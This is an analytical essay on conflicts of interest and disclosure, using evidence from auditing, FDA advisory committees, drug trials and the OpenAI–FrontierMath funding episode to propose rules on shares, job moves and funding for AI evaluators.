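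The most informative evidence of a group's independence is a record of opposing its funder on an issue that matters to the funder, while still taking its money. Opposition before the first grant shows only what the group was willing to do then. Complaints about minor product features are also weak evidence, because a company can tolerate many of them. For a drug company, the important issue may be price, and for an AI developer it may be legal liability or a delayed launch. If a group has never disagreed with its funder on such an issue, outsiders can't tell whether it agrees with the company, fears losing the grant, or has not yet had to choose.

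## Personal financial ties and what disclosure does about them

An organisation can have sound rules about its own money and still rely on someone with a personal stake in the company it judges, such as shares, consulting fees or hopes of a job there. Researchers have studied these ties mainly among auditors, doctors and scientists. The usual remedy is disclosure, which takes little effort and lets the person keep working. Disclosure gives readers some useful information, but it doesn't make the person with the tie more objective, and in some experiments it made their advice worse.

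### Bias that people don't notice in themselves

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most auditors who go easy on a client do not know they are doing it. An auditor who wants the accounts to be sound notices evidence that they are and examines contrary evidence more critically. Auditors also only have to approve figures the client has prepared, and people accept a slanted proposal from someone else more readily than they would make one themselves.

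Small concessions can lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who allows a practice at the edge of the rules in the first year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are actively hiding what they have done. At every step, the auditor would lose income and goodwill immediately by objecting, but only risks punishment later by staying quiet. An auditor who hopes to be hired by the client has even more reason to stay quiet.

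If this is right, experts who insist that money doesn't affect them may be sincere, but their assurances are weak evidence. Penalties for fraud also miss much of the problem, because they deter only people who know they are doing something wrong.

The 2006 paper draws on other people's experiments, but three of its authors, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, later tested the idea on 139 professional auditors at a large US accounting firm. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), they gave each auditor five cases in which accounting rules provided no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and half read that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21% (p = 0.037).

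That is about one extra approval in every 12 cases, caused only by imagining a different client. The auditors were probably more careful than usual, since all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse and the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". But the cases were hypothetical, so the effect could be larger or smaller in real audits.

In a second experiment, 56 members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. Afterwards the researchers asked each agent for a private, impartial valuation and offered a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure. The panel's figure was $14 million, while sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents admitted to some bias, but the amount they estimated accounted for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

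Some agents received a flat fee, while others earned more if their client did well, or had a chance of winning further business. These differences did not significantly affect the private valuations, but each group was so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund may therefore leave some bias in place if the evaluators still think of the developer as their client.

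### Investigators with a stake in the drug's maker

Companies usually pay for a drug trial through a university or hospital, whereas consulting fees and shares benefit the investigator personally. To separate the two, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 and looked for payments from the drug's manufacturer to the first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions (*Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, 2017).

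Of the 397 investigators, 58% had a financial tie. Consulting or advisory fees were the most common kind (39%), and 10% of investigators owned shares. The researchers found a tie for 34 investigators only by searching elsewhere, although the journal had given the authors a chance to declare it.

The drug succeeded in 78% of the trials whose investigators had a financial tie (103 of 132) and in 52% of the others (33 of 63). After adjustment for whether industry had helped fund the trial, the odds ratio was 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7). From a baseline of 52%, that corresponds to a success rate of about 80%, or a risk ratio of roughly 1.5. The association also held among industry-funded trials, but too few trials had no industry funding to tell whether it held among those.

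These results make it unlikely that trial funding explains the whole pattern, but they don't show that fees changed anyone's findings. A company may hire consultants who already believe in its drug, which is another form of industrial selection. About one in eight investigators worked for the manufacturer, a much closer tie than an occasional fee. The adjustment also accounted only for whether industry had paid, not how much control it had, so some of the apparent effect of personal ties may come from company control.

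Ahn and colleagues suggest having independent statisticians analyse important trials and requiring authors to publish their data. Either measure could expose a slanted analysis without anyone having to prove that the investigator meant to slant it.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. It compares members with no financial ties to members with three other kinds of connection:

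| Member's tie | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the drug's sponsor | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor alone | 4.97 | 0.005 |

At a later symposium covered by the medical news site AJMC, Pham-Kanter estimated the overall effect of a tie at about 10 percentage points. The chance of a favourable vote rose from 50% to 85% for members who advised the sponsor or owned a stake in it. By contrast, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) reports that members who had taken honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely than unpaid members to support the sponsor.

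The study gives only weak support for the idea that advisers should take money from several companies so that the interests cancel out. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could be due to chance. Members with many ties may also be prominent experts who would be harder to influence in any case.

Even if the pattern is real, spreading financial ties across companies helps only when the companies' interests differ. An AI adviser with equal stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic has little reason to favour either in a comparison of their models. But the same adviser would lose money on both stakes if a government made both companies delay a release.

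*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether committee members' financial ties affected how they voted. The evidence was more consistent for members of the public who spoke at meetings, whose odds of giving favourable testimony were three to six times higher if they had a financial conflict. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reported on research that found members' conflicts had little practical effect on the outcome of votes.

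Financial ties can influence individual committee members without changing many of the committee's decisions. Suppose one member of an 11-person committee voting on a drug becomes 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes. That vote is decisive only if the other ten split evenly, which happens about 25% of the time if each of them is equally likely to vote either way. The committee's chance of approving the drug therefore rises by only about 2.5 points. A lead evaluator who writes the final judgement on an AI model has no other voters to offset a personal bias.

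### How disclosure affects the adviser

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details. The 147 students were either estimators, who guessed how much money was in each of six jars, or advisers, who suggested an answer. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for ten seconds from about three feet away.

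Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers in one group also earned more when the estimators were accurate, while advisers in the other two earned more when the estimators guessed too high. In one of those two groups, a note in large type under the advice disclosed this incentive to the estimators. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average result | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
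|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount by which it exceeded the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators trusted the advice less, but the average gap between their guesses and the advice grew by only about $2.50. Their guesses also became more scattered, so their errors were larger even though the average guess was almost exactly right. They earned 21% less, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

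The researchers offer two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Either way, many of the advisers must have known their suggestions were too high, because they privately estimated the jars' value at about $17. The experiment is therefore better evidence that disclosure weakens self-restraint than that it increases unconscious bias.

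People tended to underestimate the coin jars, so inflated advice sometimes helped them. A follow-up with 261 people instead used houses that had sold for $175,000 to just over $200,000, and each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had a hidden one and $255,000 when they disclosed it. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which brought their guesses closer to the truth, but disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the coin-jar study.

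Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect and clients learned how good earlier advice had been. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found a similar benefit when clients could punish bad advice. Sunita Sah argued that disclosure can remind doctors of their duty to put patients first.

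Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to identify. In the first two, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true answer, so advice outside it was plainly false, but a doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug can usually give a plausible medical reason. Cain helped run the original experiments and has an interest in defending them, but the objection is sound. Reputations do not always solve the problem either. Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment with reputations at stake in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, and still warn that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse.

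This suggests that disclosure in AI will help more when a second team can repeat the evaluator's test than when the evaluator gives a broad judgement of a company's risk, because leniency in such a judgement is hard to prove.

### How disclosure affects readers

Readers notice who paid for a study. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 US internal medicine specialists. The study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), whose blog post *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) gives the number of participants as 269. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial's methods and whether the summary named a drug company, the publicly funded National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder.

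The doctors recognised better methods and gave them more weight. But Medical Xpress (2012) reported that, at every level of quality, they were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. This is an odds ratio of 0.52, so if 50% of doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about 34% would do so after an otherwise identical company-funded trial.

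Kesselheim and colleagues worried that doctors were ignoring good evidence, and thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods. Later evidence supports part of that concern, suggesting that doctors who assume industry funding means poor methods will often be wrong. *Comparing the clinical trial characteristics of industry-funded trials and non-industry-funded trials* found that, in three leading journals, industry-funded trials were more likely than others to be blinded and to post their results.

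Still, the doctors had good reason to discount the results somewhat. Companies can get favourable evidence by choosing a weak comparison drug or leaving other trials unpublished, and readers can learn little about either from a summary of one trial. But it is hard to know how much to discount. Readers can't tell from a disclosure statement whether the money affected a particular study, so they tend to treat sound and distorted work alike.

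Readers may also fail to discount a number even when they know someone chose it to mislead them. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

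Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can also make clients feel pressure to follow advice given in person, because rejecting it would look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure eases if clients can decide in private. This problem matters less for someone reading a published AI evaluation than for an executive whose adviser is in the room.

Disclosure is still worth requiring, because readers can't investigate a tie they don't know about. It gives them a reason to look for independent evidence, and it lets an editor or regulator exclude someone whose conflict is too serious. But it works only if people disclose, and readers could see fewer than half of the ties in social media research published in leading journals. The adviser's judgement needs other protection, such as removing the financial interest or having someone without one check the work.

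### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released a mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed unpublished problems, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the test. The public had not known about that support.

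Many contributors hadn't known either. In January 2025, after a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, explained that Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, and had not named the lab. Besiroglu said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, reported that six major contributors had not known OpenAI would have special access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

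OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally. There is no public evidence that it broke this promise. But a company that has the answers can gain an advantage without training on them, for example by using the test to decide which version of a model to develop further.

Epoch then published a fuller account of who owned the problems and who could see them. It set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and said it would aim to tell future contributors about funding and data access from the start. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems, so this result does not show that the earlier score was false.

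The late disclosure harmed contributors more than readers, who could still reconsider the score in December. The mathematicians had already handed over their work, much as several charities endorsed OpenAI's child safety coalition before learning who funded it. The line Epoch first added to its paper also left out OpenAI's access to the answers, the most important fact for judging the score. A test-maker should disclose who can see the questions and solutions as prominently as who paid for them. Withholding some solutions from the developer does more than disclosure, because it lets outsiders check whether a model does worse on problems whose answers its developer hasn't seen.

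### Rules on shares and job moves

An evaluator who discloses owning shares in a developer still has a financial interest in their price until the shares are sold. Suppose an evaluator earning $200,000 a year owns $1 million of a developer's shares. A report that lowers the share price by 10% would cost the evaluator $100,000, or half a year's salary. Readers may appreciate the disclosure, but it would not reduce that loss.

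Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no direct shares in the AI company they audit and disclose any indirect interests. Everyone else on the audit could keep their shares but would have to disclose them. The stricter rule for lead auditors makes sense because they decide what the audit covers and what it concludes. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, also requires disclosure of conflicts.

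A lead auditor could conceal that a subcontractor with a conflict of interest did the substantive work. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. The rule would be stronger if it also covered anyone who drafts the conclusions, whatever their title. A specialist who owns shares could still run a narrow test that someone else can repeat.

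Some holdings are hard to avoid. An evaluator's pension may include an index fund that owns a little of almost every large company, though such a small indirect stake is unlikely to matter much. Former employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares quickly. An evaluator who cannot sell yet could work on other companies, although these may compete with the one whose shares the evaluator owns. A public register of auditors' affiliations and shareholdings, which Brundage and colleagues also propose, would make such problems easier to spot.

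The FDA's experience shows that a regulator can exclude people with conflicts of interest and still fill its committees. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined 17 meetings of FDA committees that discuss opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA invited about 29 members to each meeting and, after reviewing them for conflicts, excluded members 15 times, or roughly 3% of invitations. It can also let someone with a conflict take part if their expertise is important enough, and did so once. AI has a much smaller pool of experts, so an AI regulator might need more exceptions, but it could publish the reason for each one.

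Job moves are harder to regulate than shares because the hope of a job leaves no record. An evaluator may soften a report months before applying to the developer. Someone who leaves a developer to become an evaluator may have to judge former colleagues or systems they helped build. Brundage and colleagues therefore want waiting periods for moves in both directions, with a possible exception for narrow technical work under an independent lead auditor.

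Such moves are common in a small field. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, founded the research group from which METR grew, led safety work at the US government's AI institute, and joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in 2026. Few people have that range of experience, and a permanent ban on moving would deprive each institution of it. A waiting period would at least put time between an evaluator's last report and first day in the new job.

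Evaluators may struggle to impose that wait themselves, because California, where several leading developers are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining another employer. US auditing law avoids this problem by penalising the accounting firm instead of stopping the employee from leaving. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or takes one of its top finance jobs within a year, the firm cannot audit that company. Moore and colleagues considered the US restrictions clearly insufficient, because auditors at every level often go to work for clients. A similar rule for AI audits should cover anyone who helped reach the audit's conclusions.

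### Refusing money and refusing papers

Some medical journals decided that disclosure was not enough for tobacco-funded research and stopped accepting it. The American Thoracic Society's journals did so in the 1990s and *PLoS Medicine* in 2010. The *BMJ* and three related journals, *Heart*, *Thorax* and *BMJ Open*, followed in 2013.

The *BMJ* had once argued the opposite, when it defended publishing a 2003 study by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat of about 35,000 Californians who had never smoked. The study found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and deaths from lung cancer or heart disease. The paper disclosed that the Center for Indoor Air Research had paid for part of the work. Critics objected that smoking was so common when the study began in 1959 that many of the people counted as unexposed had breathed plenty of smoke. The journal's editor, Richard Smith, argued that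 suppressing a study because of its funder would be bad for science.

Journals that ban tobacco-funded research exclude some good work. Most scientists with Council for Tobacco Research grants seem to have done honest research, and readers can examine a study's methods whoever paid for it. Companies may also respond to a ban by hiding their funding behind intermediaries, which leaves readers knowing less than before about who paid for a study. An editor who rejects tobacco-funded research has to explain why research funded by drug companies is acceptable, when that funding is also associated with favourable conclusions.

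When the *BMJ*'s editors stopped accepting tobacco-funded research in 2013, they argued that the industry had used research to create ignorance and gain respectability. Disclosure does not prevent either, because a company can cite the journal and leave out the funding statement. Peer reviewers also see one paper at a time, so they can't tell whether a company has selected its researchers or left other results unpublished. The editors could still accept drug trials because medicine needs new drugs and companies pay for much of the testing, whereas cigarettes offer patients no comparable benefit.

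The case for a ban is strongest when an industry has a long record of deception and others can study the subject without its help. The tobacco industry met both conditions. AI developers do not clearly have such a record, and they control the unreleased models and internal records that some of the most important studies require. Rejecting all research they fund would discard much of what outsiders know about their systems.

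A narrower refusal would suit AI better. Journals and conferences could reject company-funded evaluations of the company's own products if the company could veto publication. They could also require authors to state what data the company withheld, and reject papers whose conclusions depend on evidence that no independent reviewer has seen. Academics would then have a strong reason to negotiate better terms before starting work, because a study they could not publish in a good journal would do little for their careers.
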